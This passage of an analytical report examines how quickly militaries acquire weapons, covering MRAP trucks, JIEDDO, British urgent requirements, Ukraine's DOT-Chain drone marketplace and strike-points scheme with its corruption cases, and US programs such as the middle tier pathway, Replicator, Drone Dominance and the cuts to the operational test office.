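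They agreed that a soldier hit by a bomb is safer in an MRAP, but argued that people change their behaviour. Insurgents who cannot destroy a truck may attack soldiers on foot, and crews who feel safer may take more risks. The study found that tank units given heavier trucks used their tanks less. A comparison of attacks on vehicles would count the lives saved inside the trucks but miss any resulting deaths elsewhere.

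This is a good objection to the official figures, but it does not show that MRAPs saved few lives. Most MRAPs arrived when violence in Iraq was already falling, and an effect on deaths is hard to detect when there are few deaths. Within a province, commanders may also have given the trucks to the units in most danger, which would make the trucks look less effective than they were. Rohlfs and Sullivan themselves found tentative signs that MRAPs would have been worth their cost in heavier fighting.

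Gates's claim that the trucks saved thousands of lives needs more support than it has. The Army lost an average of 34 soldiers a month in the theatre studied, or about 2,400 over 71 months, and most died before the heavy trucks arrived in large numbers. His claim also covered other services and Afghanistan, but for the trucks to have saved thousands, the death toll without them would still have had to be very high. If the trucks were most valuable during heavy fighting, the most harmful part of the program was the 21 months before the first contract.

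### Counting gadgets and keeping them

Apart from armour, the Pentagon's main response to roadside bombs was the Joint Improvised Explosive Device Defeat Organization (JIEDDO), which grew out of an Army task force. It received more than $18 billion between 2006 and 2011 for jammers, detectors, intelligence and training.

JIEDDO was slower than other sponsors at the start, taking a median of seven months to assign a request to an organisation, compared with one month elsewhere. Officials said it often received problems with no obvious solution, such as how to detect homemade explosives from a distance. The extra time could be useful. When JIEDDO compared two handheld detectors for buried bombs, both failed at first, and engineers fixed one much sooner than the other. A sponsor that had picked one without comparing them might have sent troops the wrong device.

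GAO reported in 2012 that the Pentagon had no complete list of its projects against roadside bombs, and later that year identified 1,340 possible projects across the department. Without a complete list, nobody could reliably tell which projects duplicated each other. An earlier GAO audit of 56 projects at JIEDDO, the Pentagon's counter-bomb organisation, found that 26 had bypassed the organisation's own review process.

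Measuring results was harder still, because the enemy adapted. Jammers that blocked radio signals led bomb-makers to use wires and pressure plates, so a jammer that worked perfectly could lose much of its value within months. The wider urgent-needs system had no formal way to report how equipment performed. GAO's *Warfighter Support*, a 2010 audit, describes one product that stayed in the field for 18 months without meeting the troops' needs.

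The Army's Rapid Equipping Force, created in 2002 after soldiers in Afghanistan had to search caves by hand, worked on a smaller scale. One of its first purchases was a small robot to enter caves ahead of the soldiers. Its teams visited units, asked what they lacked and bought commercial products, often within months. An Army board later decided whether to adopt each item permanently, support it only while the war lasted or drop it. Only a minority became permanent programs.

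A low adoption rate can be acceptable for an office that buys inexpensive items to test whether they help. But equipment outside the Army's standard lists still needed spare parts, storage and transport. By March 2011 the Army had more than $4 billion worth of such equipment in Iraq, and GAO's *Warfighter Support* (2011) called for better cost analysis and oversight. The Army closed the Rapid Equipping Force in 2021, after the large deployments it served had ended.

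### Britain's urgent requirements

Britain had a similar route, Urgent Operational Requirements. The Treasury paid for approved purchases from a national reserve, so they did not compete for money with the Ministry of Defence's long-term programs. The Treasury normally covered the first year of support as well. After that, the ministry had to pay from its own budget or give up the equipment, so it had to consider the running costs sooner than the Pentagon did with MRAPs.

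The National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, judged in 2004 that the urgent buying process delivered useful equipment quickly. Its 2009 report on operations in Iraq and Afghanistan was also broadly positive about the equipment, but found that too little of it was available for training at home. Sending every new vehicle straight to the war made deliveries look fast, but meant that some soldiers first learned to use the equipment after they deployed.

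The Iraq Inquiry, an official investigation chaired by Sir John Chilcot, was much more critical in 2016. British troops had patrolled in Snatch Land Rovers, lightly armoured vehicles designed for Northern Ireland, long after roadside bombs became a serious threat. The ministry ordered about 100 Mastiffs, a version of the American Cougar MRAP, in the summer of 2006, and the first reached Iraq around the end of the year. The inquiry concluded that the delays before that order "should not have been tolerated".

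The inquiry found that lack of money had not directly prevented the ministry from buying better vehicles. It was unclear who was responsible for identifying such a gap in equipment, and the Army's leaders were preoccupied with a future family of armoured vehicles. These findings do not really contradict the auditors', because the process worked well once a request entered it, but no one had made sure that the most important request was submitted.

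### When everything is urgent

The fast programs in both countries relied on technology that already worked, money from outside the normal budget and senior officials who could settle disputes. It is hard to tell from the records how much each of these helped. In GAO's sample, 2 of the 11 projects with several senior backers reported funding problems, compared with 5 of the 6 with no senior backers. The backers may have solved funding problems or chosen projects that were already easy to fund.

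Sullivan argued that any program could use simple requirements and mature technology, but that the MRAP's top priority rating and nearly unlimited funds could not be extended to everything. American officials had found by 1942 that a priority rating moves one order for steel ahead of another but does not produce more steel.

Offices that approve, test and contract have limited capacity too. Suppose one can handle ten requests a month on average. In the simplest model of a queue, with requests arriving at random, a request takes an average of six days to complete if five arrive each month, one month if nine do and five months if 9.8 do. Marking some requests as urgent speeds them up by delaying the rest, so the average time stays the same if all of them are marked urgent.

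Creating more channels for urgent buying does not necessarily help. GAO's *Warfighter Support*, a March 2011 audit, found at least 31 organisations handling urgent needs, with overlapping roles and many places to submit a request. Extra offices can add capacity, but they may also compete for the same engineers, test ranges and contracting officers.

A priority lane can therefore stay fast only if somebody keeps most requests out of it or adds capacity at the slowest step. For AI software, that step may well be testing and security approval. One surveillance project shipped its equipment to Afghanistan, then had to wait three months for officials to accredit the network, ground station and aircraft, a delay that buying the software faster would not have shortened.

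## Reports from Ukraine's wartime drone buying

American and British urgent-needs offices sped up some requests by putting them ahead of others. Ukraine, which has been fighting Russia's full-scale invasion since February 2022, went further by letting combat units choose much of their own equipment. They mostly choose drones, especially small first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers into a target by watching the onboard camera's feed. The defence ministry, which runs the program, says deliveries became very fast. Auditors and investigators found a great deal of waste and alleged fraud in Ukraine's wartime buying.

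### From workshop to front

In 2023 the Ukrainian government shortened the approval procedure for new drones and let makers earn up to 25 percent profit. Once the ministry has checked a model and given it a stock number, units can buy it with public money. In April 2023 the government launched Brave1, which UNITED24 Media's *Brave1 Market Lets Ukrainian Troops Trade Combat Points for Unmanned Ground Vehicles* describes as a platform connecting companies that develop defence technology.

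In early 2025 the ministry began sending brigades about 2.5 billion hryvnias a month, roughly $60 million, to spend on drones themselves. That July its arms buyer, the Defence Procurement Agency, opened an online marketplace called DOT-Chain Defence. A unit picks equipment from the catalogue, and the agency signs the contract, pays the maker and arranges delivery. During the pilot an order needed only three electronic signatures, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Within two months of DOT-Chain Defence's launch*.

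Units also receive points for confirmed strikes, which they can spend on equipment in Brave1 Market, a second online catalogue. The first exchange under the current version of the scheme took six days from order to delivery, according to Digital State UA's *Ukraine's Brave1 Market*.

These arrangements save time mainly because officials do the slow work before anyone places an order. When a Ukrainian unit orders, it has a budget or points, a list of approved products and an agency ready to sign the contract. The same slow work had delayed urgent American purchases for Iraq and Afghanistan, even when the product was already on the market.

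### What the delivery figures measure

*DOT-Chain Defence* (h.ua, 2026) gives the ministry's latest figures for the marketplace, and *Міноборони підтвердило затримки з оплатами виробникам за програмою «єБали»* (h.ua, 2026) gives its latest figures for the points scheme.

| | DOT-Chain marketplace, November 2026 | Points scheme, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Drones and other items | More than 1.5 million delivered | More than 750,000 ordered |
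| Value | More than UAH 100 billion delivered (about $2.2 billion) | More than UAH 51.9 billion ordered, almost 40 billion delivered |
| Average delivery from stock | 8 days | 7–10 days |

The two columns cannot be added together, because DOT-Chain also handles payment and delivery for equipment that units buy with points. The marketplace supplied only about one in five of the drones that the agency bought. That share excludes drones from volunteers. *Ukraine's anti-corruption agencies team up with top volunteer* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that one volunteer fund alone has bought 299,365 drones.

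The eight-day average covers only goods already in stock. Goods that the maker still has to build take about six weeks. In August 2025 the Defence Procurement Agency's *1,000 drones delivered to the frontline in less than two weeks* (2025) called the new system more than four times faster than the standard procedure, which suggests that the standard procedure took about two months. If so, the marketplace saves only a couple of weeks on drones not yet built. The larger saving depends on makers building drones before they have orders, at their own risk.

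Officers and drone makers often say that a design stays useful for a few weeks to a few months before the enemy finds a countermeasure. These are impressions, and the interval surely differs between a change of radio frequency and a new airframe. The catalogue's growth gives a rough idea of the pace. It listed 1,181 items in August 2026, according to InternetUA's *Через DOT-Chain Defence військові за рік отримали понад мільйон дронів* (2026), and more than 1,800 in November, though some of the additions may be minor variants or new kinds of equipment.

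Russian forces learned to jam the two radio frequencies that most Ukrainian FPV drones used for video, and makers responded with drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot affect. Nearly a third of the first 100,000 FPV drones from the marketplace were fibre-optic, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Through DOT-Chain Defence, the military has received over 100,000 FPV drones*.

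### Cheap failures and many suppliers

Items from the marketplace averaged about $1,500 each. A brigade could buy 20 each of six new drone models for about $180,000 and learn within days which worked against the jamming on its part of the front. If five models failed, it would have wasted $150,000 and could order more of the sixth. In the 1930s, by contrast, the US Navy was reluctant to destroy $10,000 torpedoes in tests.

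The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine quotes Taras Chmut, a member of the agency's supervisory board, as arguing that buying for stock fails because a unit gets "some drone" when it needs one with particular characteristics. About 300 Ukrainian makers now compete for orders, so a unit can switch if a product disappoints. The agency's director said firms with regular orders had greatly increased their output.

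It is unclear how much of this choice will remain. LB.ua's *Раніше це був закритий клуб* (2026) reports that the ministry is moving purchases to tenders in which the lowest price is the main criterion. A drone with a lower price can cost more per hit. If a $500 drone hits its target 20 percent of the time, each hit costs $2,500. A $700 drone that hits 35 percent of the time costs $2,000 per hit, but it would lose the tender. The ministry could use its strike records to compare drones by cost per hit, and it says it already uses them to set requirements for central purchases.

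Small suppliers also need prompt payment. In September 2026 the ministry admitted it was paying makers late under the points scheme. An industry group said some companies were owed between UAH 24 million and several hundred million. The ministry blamed procedures for refinancing the scheme with European Union loans. Mariana Bezuhla, a member of parliament, blamed a parliamentary committee whose consent the ministry has needed since June to spend part of its tax revenue, according to Pressorg24's *Выплаты по программе «єБали» задерживаются*. She said the law set no deadline for the committee to answer. If so, it could hold up payments indefinitely.

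### What points reward

To earn points, a unit generally needs two videos of a strike, one from the attacking drone and one from a second drone that records the result. Officials check the footage. Shevko (2025), in *Ukraine's drone war gets gamified*, reports that a dead Russian infantryman was initially worth 3 points and a tank 40. Some crews went after armoured vehicles while infantry came dangerously close, so the military raised an infantryman's value to 6 points and then 12. Capturing a soldier earns ten times as much as killing one, according to the BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points*.

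Crews respond to the rates. Some infantry units set up drone teams to earn points, according to a press report reposted by Low (2025). The ministry can therefore redirect thousands of people by changing a rate, but it also misdirects them if it sets the rate wrong. In mid-2025 one officer complained that a skilled Russian drone operator was worth only 3.2 points despite being far more dangerous than an infantryman. By May 2026 drone pilots were worth twice as much as infantrymen, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026).

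Commanders disagree about how much harm the incentives did. Ryan O'Leary, an American who had commanded a Ukrainian company, started the dispute by writing that points encouraged crews to hunt nearby infantry instead of attacking supply lines 10 to 40 kilometres behind the front (Gusiev, *Combat commanders argue over why the front is faltering*). Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, confirmed that his units hit targets at an average depth of only 1.44 kilometres. But he said that the army's corps commanders asked for strikes on infantry, and that he needed three times as many crews to reach further. Another officer blamed Russian jamming and interceptors. All of these explanations could be true, and the average depth doesn't show how much each contributed. The ministry later adjusted the points again, and by June 2026 crews had a reason to attack trucks more than 100 kilometres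 from the front, according to the analyst quoted in *Ukraine 'E-Points' System Steers Units Toward More Strategic Targets* (2026).

Points also favour units that already have plenty of drones. Suppose one unit makes 300 hits with 1,000 drones and another makes 60 hits with 100. The first earns five times as many points, although the second gets twice as many hits per drone. Crews told Shevko that poorly equipped units could not catch up, and that some units kept intelligence from their neighbours. Yuriy Fedorenko, a drone commander, replied that selfish officers were to blame and that most units cooperated.

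Much useful work leaves no video. A crew may be unable to film a strike because the only camera is on the drone that explodes, or because the target is 15 kilometres behind the lines, where no second drone can follow. A unit that keeps its sector quiet has little to film. The ministry has added points for reconnaissance, supply runs and evacuations, which fills some of these gaps. But units have no reason to upload their misses or strikes on the wrong target, so the footage is a poor record of how often drones fail. *More than 181,000 drones, UGVs, EW systems and other equipment* reports that Ukraine and its partners use the strike videos to train AI models, so the missing footage matters beyond the points scheme.

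There is also no good evidence of how much the scheme contributes to Russian losses. Ukrainian officials said that drones killed or incapacitated more than 35,200 Russian troops in April 2026, but this figure does not separate the dead from the wounded, some of whom may return to fight. Losses rose after Ukraine increased the reward for hitting infantry, but Russia was also sending more small groups forward on foot, which gave drones more soldiers to hit. By mid-2025 the scheme covered about 90 percent of Ukraine's drone forces, which left few outside it for comparison. Mykhailo Fedorov, who launched the scheme as digital minister, had become defence minister by early 2026, so the official reporting its success had a stake in it.

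### Eggs, mortar rounds and a fight over the agency

The first big procurement scandal of the war concerned food. In January 2023 the journalist Yurii Nikolov reported in the newspaper ZN.UA that the defence ministry had agreed to pay 17 hryvnias each for eggs that cost about 7 in Kyiv shops. The contract was for meals that year, so the press caught it within weeks. A deputy minister resigned a few days after the report. The public could compare the egg price with shop prices, but few people outside the military can check the price or quality of a mortar round.

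Soldiers discovered the defective mortar rounds when they fired them, and complained publicly in November 2024. Ukraine's security service arrested managers at the plant the following April. Meduza's *Unpublished audits obtained by The New York Times* (2026) identifies the supplier as the Pavlohrad Chemical Plant and reports that the Defence Procurement Agency kept giving it contracts, worth hundreds of millions of dollars, even after a corruption case implicated its director. The soldiers' complaints revealed the defects, but the agency did not act on them.

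By then the agency had been through a dispute over who controlled it. In January 2025 its supervisory board voted to keep the director, Maryna Bezrukova. The defence minister, Rustem Umerov, said the agency had performed badly and replaced her with Arsen Zhumadilov. Within days the National Anti-Corruption Bureau, an independent investigative body, opened a case into whether Umerov had abused his office. Whether or not his complaint was justified, a supervisory board is a weak check if the minister can overrule it. Zhumadilov resigned on August 31, 2026.

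A week later The New York Times published findings from audits by the State Audit Service and the ministry's own auditors. The auditors estimated that Ukraine had lost about $1.2 billion in 2024 to fraud, waste and mismanagement in arms buying. Eighteen companies had won new contracts after failing to fulfil earlier ones. One had promised 600 specialised drones and delivered none, then won a contract for 1,950 more and delivered 50 of them on time. Because the audit reports were classified, the public learned of the total nearly two years after much of the money had gone.

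The auditors also found dozens of contracts that had not gone to the lowest bidder, which added at least UAH 5.4 billion ($129 million) in costs, according to Fakti. Olena Tregub, who heads an anti-corruption group, said officials sometimes had plausible reasons to reject a low bid. A bidder may be unable to deliver, for example, and the agency's record with such firms suggests it should have rejected more of them.

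### Corruption in drone purchases

The anti-corruption bureau and a specialised prosecutor's office allege that officials and suppliers embezzled money in 2023, after the government gave the State Special Communications Service UAH 30 billion for drones. Some prices were as much as 90 percent too high. In August 2026 investigators named five more suspects and raised the estimated loss from UAH 90 million to 254 million, according to ForUA's *Дрони для ЗСУ купували дорожче на 90%*. They have since finished the investigation, which covers more than 5,000 drones, as Радіо Свобода's *НАБУ і САП завершили розслідування щодо розтрати 254 мільйонів гривень* reports. They finished about three years after the purchases, and a court has yet to rule on the allegations.

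In July 2025 parliament voted to end the independence of both bodies, but restored it nine days later after street protests. Two days after the reversal, the two bodies accused a member of parliament, local officials and National Guard personnel of taking kickbacks of up to 30 percent on drones and jammers. In May 2026 they announced a case involving a $1 million bribe over drones for the border guard, according to *Хабар у $1 млн за дрони для ДПСУ* (Радченко, 2026).

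Journalists also found that a Prague company, Reactive Drone, bought Chinese drones for about 36 million Czech crowns over two years and sold them to the Ukrainian army for 692 million, about 19 times what it paid (Сергієнко, 2026, *Європейські журналісти виявили непрозорі схеми постачання дронів для ЗСУ*).

The purchases of 2023 and 2024 predate the marketplace, so they don't show whether it reduces corruption. Its catalogue makes similar products easy to compare, and the soldier who picks a drone does not pay for it. The marketplace also cuts out the dealers who, according to an audit that Komersant reports, handled 83 percent of defence contracts and took a commission of about 3 percent. But a maker could still bribe a commander to choose its product, and the catalogue cannot prevent theft after delivery. In April 2026 Ukrainian police reported a scheme to sell drones that the state had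 issued to troops, according to Радіо Свобода's *ОГП повідомив про розслідування заволодіння бюджетними коштами на закупівлі дронів*.

In November 2026 the anti-corruption agencies agreed to keep exchanging procurement information with the volunteer fund that had bought nearly 300,000 drones. This is a sensible way to look for fraud, because the fund has bought enough drones to know what they should cost.

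### Copying the system in peacetime

The ministry says NATO, France and the United States have announced similar marketplaces. The Pentagon's earlier Replicator program tried to field thousands of cheap drones within two years. Canada has a drone marketplace too, but Shephard's *Canada's new military drone marketplace targets rapid acquisition pipeline* reports that the government has not settled the quantities, the mix of equipment or the deadline for a promised tenfold expansion.

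A peacetime military can copy Ukraine's approved catalogue, unit budgets and the agency that handles the paperwork, but it cannot get the same feedback from combat. Ukrainian crews learn within days whether a drone gets past Russian jamming. A peacetime unit has to rely on exercises, and its own jammers may not resemble an enemy's. The military also has to keep some drones in stock for a war that may never come, and those drones will go out of date. Small, regular orders would help keep manufacturers in business and designs current, but the country would have fewer drones on the first day of a war.

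Peacetime forces also have less reason to accept dangerous equipment. A Ukrainian unit may prefer a drone that fails one time in five to no drone at all. In training, the same drone could injure someone without saving anyone else.

Learning from failures in use works badly for costly systems. The United States cannot test the Sentinel missile by buying several kinds of missile and seeing which fail in a war. Even with cheap equipment, frequent use reveals common faults much sooner than rare ones. A crew could use a targeting program fifty times without seeing an error, even if it picks the wrong target once in a thousand strikes.

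Cheap AI software can still fail on a large scale. If 100 drones of different designs each have a one-in-five chance of failing, and the causes are unrelated, about 20 will fail. If all 100 run the same AI model and an update introduces a serious fault, all of them may fail on the same day. Buying from many drone makers offers little protection if they all use the same model. An army could still let its units choose among AI tools, as long as someone tests each model and each major update before it enters the catalogue.

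## Audits of the fast pathways created since 2016

Ukraine saved time by approving drones before anyone ordered them. The United States has relied more on letting programs skip reviews, mainly through the middle tier pathway. After eight years of programs using that pathway, auditors have found little sign that it gets large weapons to troops sooner.

### What the middle tier waives and keeps

Middle tier programs skip the requirements process and most milestone reviews. They also never count as major programs, a status that normally applies once expected spending passes $1 billion on development or $4.5 billion on production. Other checks depend on that status. If a middle tier program overran its budget as badly as the Sentinel missile did, the Nunn-McCurdy law would not require the Pentagon to justify the program to Congress. The operational test office also does not automatically have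 to approve the program's test plans or report on the weapon before full production.

Programs on the pathway still face several checks. Congress must approve their funding. Program offices send data on cost, schedule and technology to the defence secretary's office along with their budget plans, and every program must go through cybersecurity testing. The pathway also has a five-year limit, but programs have found ways to take longer. For example, the Army put the XM30, an infantry fighting vehicle, on the pathway in 2018. Under a rule for early entrants, its five years began only in 2021, when the Army first committed money.

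### Large programs with unready technology

In July 2026 GAO reported on 23 of the most expensive programs on the pathway, which plan to spend at least $49 billion. Their final cost will probably be higher, because many of them plan later work that this figure doesn't include.

Engineers score technology maturity from 1 to 9. At level 4, the parts have worked together in a laboratory. At level 7, a prototype has worked in realistic conditions, and GAO treats that as the minimum for starting to develop a product. It accepts level 6 for satellites because tests in space are difficult. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 programs entered the middle tier with immature technologies, some at level 3 or 4.

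Another 11 programs started without listing their critical technologies, the new or unproven parts that a weapon cannot work without. The XM30 program took seven years to produce its list, and several technologies on it turned out to be immature. Without such a list, a program office cannot know whether five years is enough.

Pentagon policy is partly to blame, because it says the pathway is not meant for programs that mainly develop technology but also lets programs use it to mature a capability before moving to another route. The second provision gives the Pentagon a partial defence against GAO's complaint that programs are ending without anything fit to field. If the purpose was to find out whether a technology works, a prototype that never reaches the troops may still have succeeded. The Navy ended work on an air-launched hypersonic anti-ship missile earlier than planned and got no weapon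 from it, but stopping early may have saved a good deal of money.

That defence works only if programs stop early or finish quickly. At least two other hypersonic missile programs have delayed their exit from the pathway by a year or more. Of four programs that entered through the fielding branch, supposedly with designs that were nearly ready, only one has fully moved into production.

GAO examined only the largest of the Pentagon's roughly 110 middle tier efforts. Smaller ones may have done better, since Tate and Dwyer both found that size and complexity are associated with delay. But the large programs receive most of the money, and seven more of that size have recently joined them.

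### The Army's headset

The Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS) is a headset that projects maps, targets and night-vision images in front of a soldier's eyes. The Army started the program in 2018 and used both branches of the middle tier, first for prototypes and then for fielding. Microsoft adapted the headset from a commercial product under an other transaction agreement.

Soldiers tested successive versions of the headsets, and many reported headaches, eyestrain or nausea. The Army nevertheless signed a production agreement in 2021 worth up to about $22 billion over ten years. In 2022 the Pentagon's inspector general warned that the Army could waste that money if soldiers would not use the headsets. Congress then refused most of the money the Army wanted for more headsets in fiscal 2023, which kept the loss far below the agreement's maximum.

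GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) reports that the estimated $1.8 billion program has not given soldiers a usable system after three versions and eight years. Nearly 10,000 headsets from the first two versions will go into storage, and the Army may use some for tests. The Army plans to replace the program with another rapid prototyping effort.

The Army had skipped reviews and collected plenty of feedback from users, as reformers recommend, but it agreed to large-scale production before that feedback was good. The inspector general could only warn, so Congress had to use its control of the money to limit the purchase.

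### Other transactions and software

The Army's headset production agreement also shows how competition works under an other transaction. If firms competed for the prototype and the winner completed it successfully, the Pentagon may give that firm the production work without another competition. This saves months and gives small companies a reason to bid, but the Pentagon gives up competing suppliers before it knows how well the product works when made in quantity.

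Use of these agreements has grown several times over. An earlier GAO audit found that annual spending on prototype agreements rose from $1.4 billion in fiscal 2016 to $3.7 billion in 2018, and it is now well above that. Evidence of results has not grown as quickly, and GAO has called for better contracting data so that the Pentagon can judge how effective the agreements are. An auditor would need to know how many prototypes led to equipment in use and how long similar projects took under ordinary contracts, not just which prototypes succeeded.

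GAO left programs on the software pathway out of its July 2026 audit of weapons, so it is also hard to judge whether they deliver their yearly releases. Two large middle tier programs had just moved to that pathway, including a ground system for missile-warning satellites. Such moves make a program's delays harder to follow, because auditors may start measuring again from the transfer.

The pathway does have better rules on user feedback. Programs must sign agreements with future users that set out how those users will take part in development. Of 48 weapon programs on other routes or still in planning, 45 told GAO they used feedback or planned to, but only 13 had or planned such an agreement. Without one, a program can ask users for their views and then ignore what they say. In 2019 GAO found that the new ground control system for GPS satellites had a growing list of problems because its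 developers had not incorporated user feedback. The Space Force cancelled the system in April 2026, so satellites already in orbit cannot use some of their most advanced features.

### Replicator and its successors

The Pentagon announced Replicator on August 28, 2023, and promised to field thousands of drones and other uncrewed systems by August 2025, cheap enough for commanders to risk losing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026). A second phase, on defence against drones, followed in September 2024.

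By the deadline, the military had received hundreds of Replicator drones. DefenseScoop's *DOD touts 'successful transition' for Replicator initiative* (2025) reports that T.S. Allen, who ran the first phase until mid-2025, said thousands more were on contract and "still rolling off the assembly line." *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline* (Maher, 2025) reports that he considered the goal met. His judgment depends on counting drones still on order, but the original promise was to put them in the hands of troops.

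The exact figure is classified, so nobody outside the government can settle it. Some members of Congress complained that they had trouble finding out even what the Pentagon was buying. DroneXL (2025), summarising a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that several of the chosen systems repeatedly failed in tests. The Pentagon later told The Washington Times (2025) that it had moved the whole portfolio to a new group under Special Operations Command.

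Replicator delivered hundreds of drones in two years, which is fast by the standards of a major program. But its task was much easier, because the Pentagon bought existing designs where it could. Replicator missed its own target, and its secrecy made it hard for Congress to find out why.

The Pentagon's next attempt, the $1.1 billion Drone Dominance Program, is more open. Companies bring small attack drones to a trial called a Gauntlet, military operators fly them, and the best performers get orders. The goal is more than 200,000 drones by 2027. The program publishes its rankings and a delivery tracker, so outsiders can see where it is late.

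The winners of the first Drone Dominance trial were behind schedule by August 2026. They were supposed to deliver half their drones within two and a half months and the rest within four and a half. After more than five months they had delivered 13,440 of the 22,320 on the tracker, or 60 percent, and only three of 11 companies had finished, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (2026). Some of the delivered drones were still awaiting inspection. The law keeps Chinese components out of American military drones, so the likely cause was a shortage of motors, batteries, chips and other parts, which shorter approval procedures cannot fix.

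The second trial went better. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* that operators flew 1,858 sorties with 23 models, and that all 11 models tested at long range reached 15 kilometres. In the first trial, only 24 percent of drones reached 10 kilometres. The comparison may overstate the improvement, since one successful flight may have been enough for a model to count, but the drones probably did improve within a few months. The Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 of the winners' drones.

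Travis Metz, who has run the program, told Reuters that it would have ordered just under 200,000 drones by February 2027 (*Pentagon says US industry still years from matching Ukraine’s wartime output*, 2026). Ukraine makes about that many every 12 days.

The Pentagon announced separately in November 2026 that one office had delivered over 25,000 systems to US forces in the Middle East that year for $782 million. More than 24,000 of these were for defence against drones, and only about 1,300 were attack drones, according to Seapower Magazine's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026). The total is a poor measure of progress towards Replicator's original goal, and the announcement includes no figures on how well the equipment worked.

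The Pentagon now wants to bring these efforts together in an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth said would "fuse procurement with operations at scale" (Vincent 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). That could give engineers the quick feedback that Ukrainian drone makers get, but one command might then decide what it needs, buy it and judge the results. A November 30 memo, which Vincent (2026) obtained for *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, sets October 1, 2027 as the command's start date and requires officials to discuss its buying powers with Congress by the end of 2026. If Congress does not act, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary," according to the memo.

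### Cuts to the operational test office

The Pentagon cut its operational test office while it was moving more programs onto faster pathways. On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilian posts, keep only one senior executive and end its contractor support within seven days.

Published figures for the cut differ because they count different things:

| Civilian posts | What the figure counts |
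|---|---|
| 126 | Authorized posts before the order |
| 106 | Posts that were filled at the time |
| 89 | Total of GAO's unit-by-unit breakdown for May 2025 |
| 30 | Authorized posts in June 2025 |
| 45 | Authorized posts in January 2026, after a partial recovery |

Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* gives the number of filled posts. The breakdown in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) may total only 89 because it omits units that the reorganization abolished. Authorized posts initially fell by 76 percent and are now 64 percent below their old level.

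The number of programs the office oversees also fell, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after four years between 237 and 266. Some programs had finished testing, merged or been cancelled, and the office decided that others no longer needed its oversight. Even so, the workload per person rose, from about two programs for each authorized civilian post before the cuts to nearly four in January 2026.

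The list has never covered the middle tier well. Congress gave the test office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to watch more of these programs, but in February 2026 only 15 of about 110 were on the list, Military Times reports. Officials in the office told GAO they feared that the services would use the pathway to avoid realistic tests. This loophole exists because the law does not explicitly put middle tier programs under the office, but the officials' fears are not evidence that any service has used it.

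Hegseth justified the cuts by saying that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" in the office, and that removing them would save more than $300 million a year. The argument about duplication has some merit, because the Army, Navy and Air Force have their own test organisations, which plan and run most of the tests, while the central office mainly approves plans and assesses results. Hegseth also accepts that speed adds risk. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said in November 2025, meaning that troops are in more danger if they have to wait for better weapons.

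However, a service's testers answer to the same leaders who want the weapon. The Navy's Mark 14 torpedo still had faults when World War II began, partly because no outsider had checked its tests. A second review is valuable when the first was wrong, though otherwise it duplicates work.

GAO found that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity to oversee testing. Staff had taken on more programs than they could handle, sometimes in fields they did not know, and the office was short of expertise in electronic warfare. Staff also lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract. GAO reported a higher risk that weapons would reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls".

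Much of this evidence comes from interviews with the office's own staff, who have an interest in its survival. GAO also did not identify any faulty weapon that the office had missed, but this is weak reassurance so soon after the cuts, because an undocumented shortfall will not appear in an audit until the weapon fails in use.

In an August 2026 letter, members of both armed services committees complained that the Pentagon had supplied no analysis to justify the cuts (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). The Pentagon could answer that criticism by publishing the review behind the order. The members added that the test office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by July 31. Those reports were one of the few ways the public could learn that a weapon did not work.

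### GAO's alternative

GAO recommends that programs adopt practices it has seen in successful companies, not go back to the slow traditional route. These companies start only with mature technology and develop less mature technology separately. They aim first for a minimum viable product, the simplest version that users would find worthwhile, and add features in later versions. At least every six months they reconsider whether the product still makes sense, and they hold back the largest sums until they have a working design.

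Under this approach, a program tests early and often. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) recommends that testers help plan a program from the start, so they can find faults while the design is still easy to change. It also recommends digital twins, which are virtual copies of a weapon that engineers update with data from the real one. Testers can try many more conditions on a digital twin than on a test range, though the results are only as accurate as the model.

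Few programs work this way. Of the 48 that GAO surveyed for its July 2026 audit, 16 had a minimum viable product or planned one that met all its criteria, and four were developing or planning a full digital twin. Program offices said digital twins need a lot of money, data and specialised staff at the outset. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations on testing, partly accepted five and rejected one, but had carried out none of them by August 2026, according to the letter from members of Congress. In July the Pentagon also agreed to require middle-tier programs either to use mature technology or to develop immature technology separately.

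The evidence for GAO's approach comes from 14 companies that GAO chose because they were innovative and financially sound, so GAO cannot say how many failed companies followed the same practices. Some weapons are also hard to build in successive versions. The Navy can add software to a submarine later, but it has to get the hull right the first time. GAO's advice suits drones and software much better, and the Gauntlet trials already follow part of it.

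### Lighter rules or ready technology

The F-15EX fighter is the middle tier's clearest success. It is a new version of an aircraft that American factories have built since the 1970s, and it entered the pathway with all its critical technologies at level 7 or higher. It reached full-rate production within five years.

Programs with the same exemptions but less mature technology did much worse than the F-15EX, so lighter rules are not enough to make a program fast. It is harder to tell whether lighter rules helped the F-15EX, because GAO's audit does not include a group of equally mature designs that went through the full set of reviews. The urgent purchases for Iraq and Afghanistan suggest that the rules affect speed once a product is ready, since most of the wait for existing products came before the contract.

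A weapon can also take years to field even when its new components are already available. The Air Force's program to put new commercial engines on its B-52 bombers began on the middle tier and then moved to the traditional route. The Air Force now expects the first usable aircraft 14 years after the program started. Similarly, the Pentagon might buy a finished commercial AI model within weeks and then spend years fitting it into an aircraft and testing the two together.

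## What happened when the Pentagon bought frontier AI quickly

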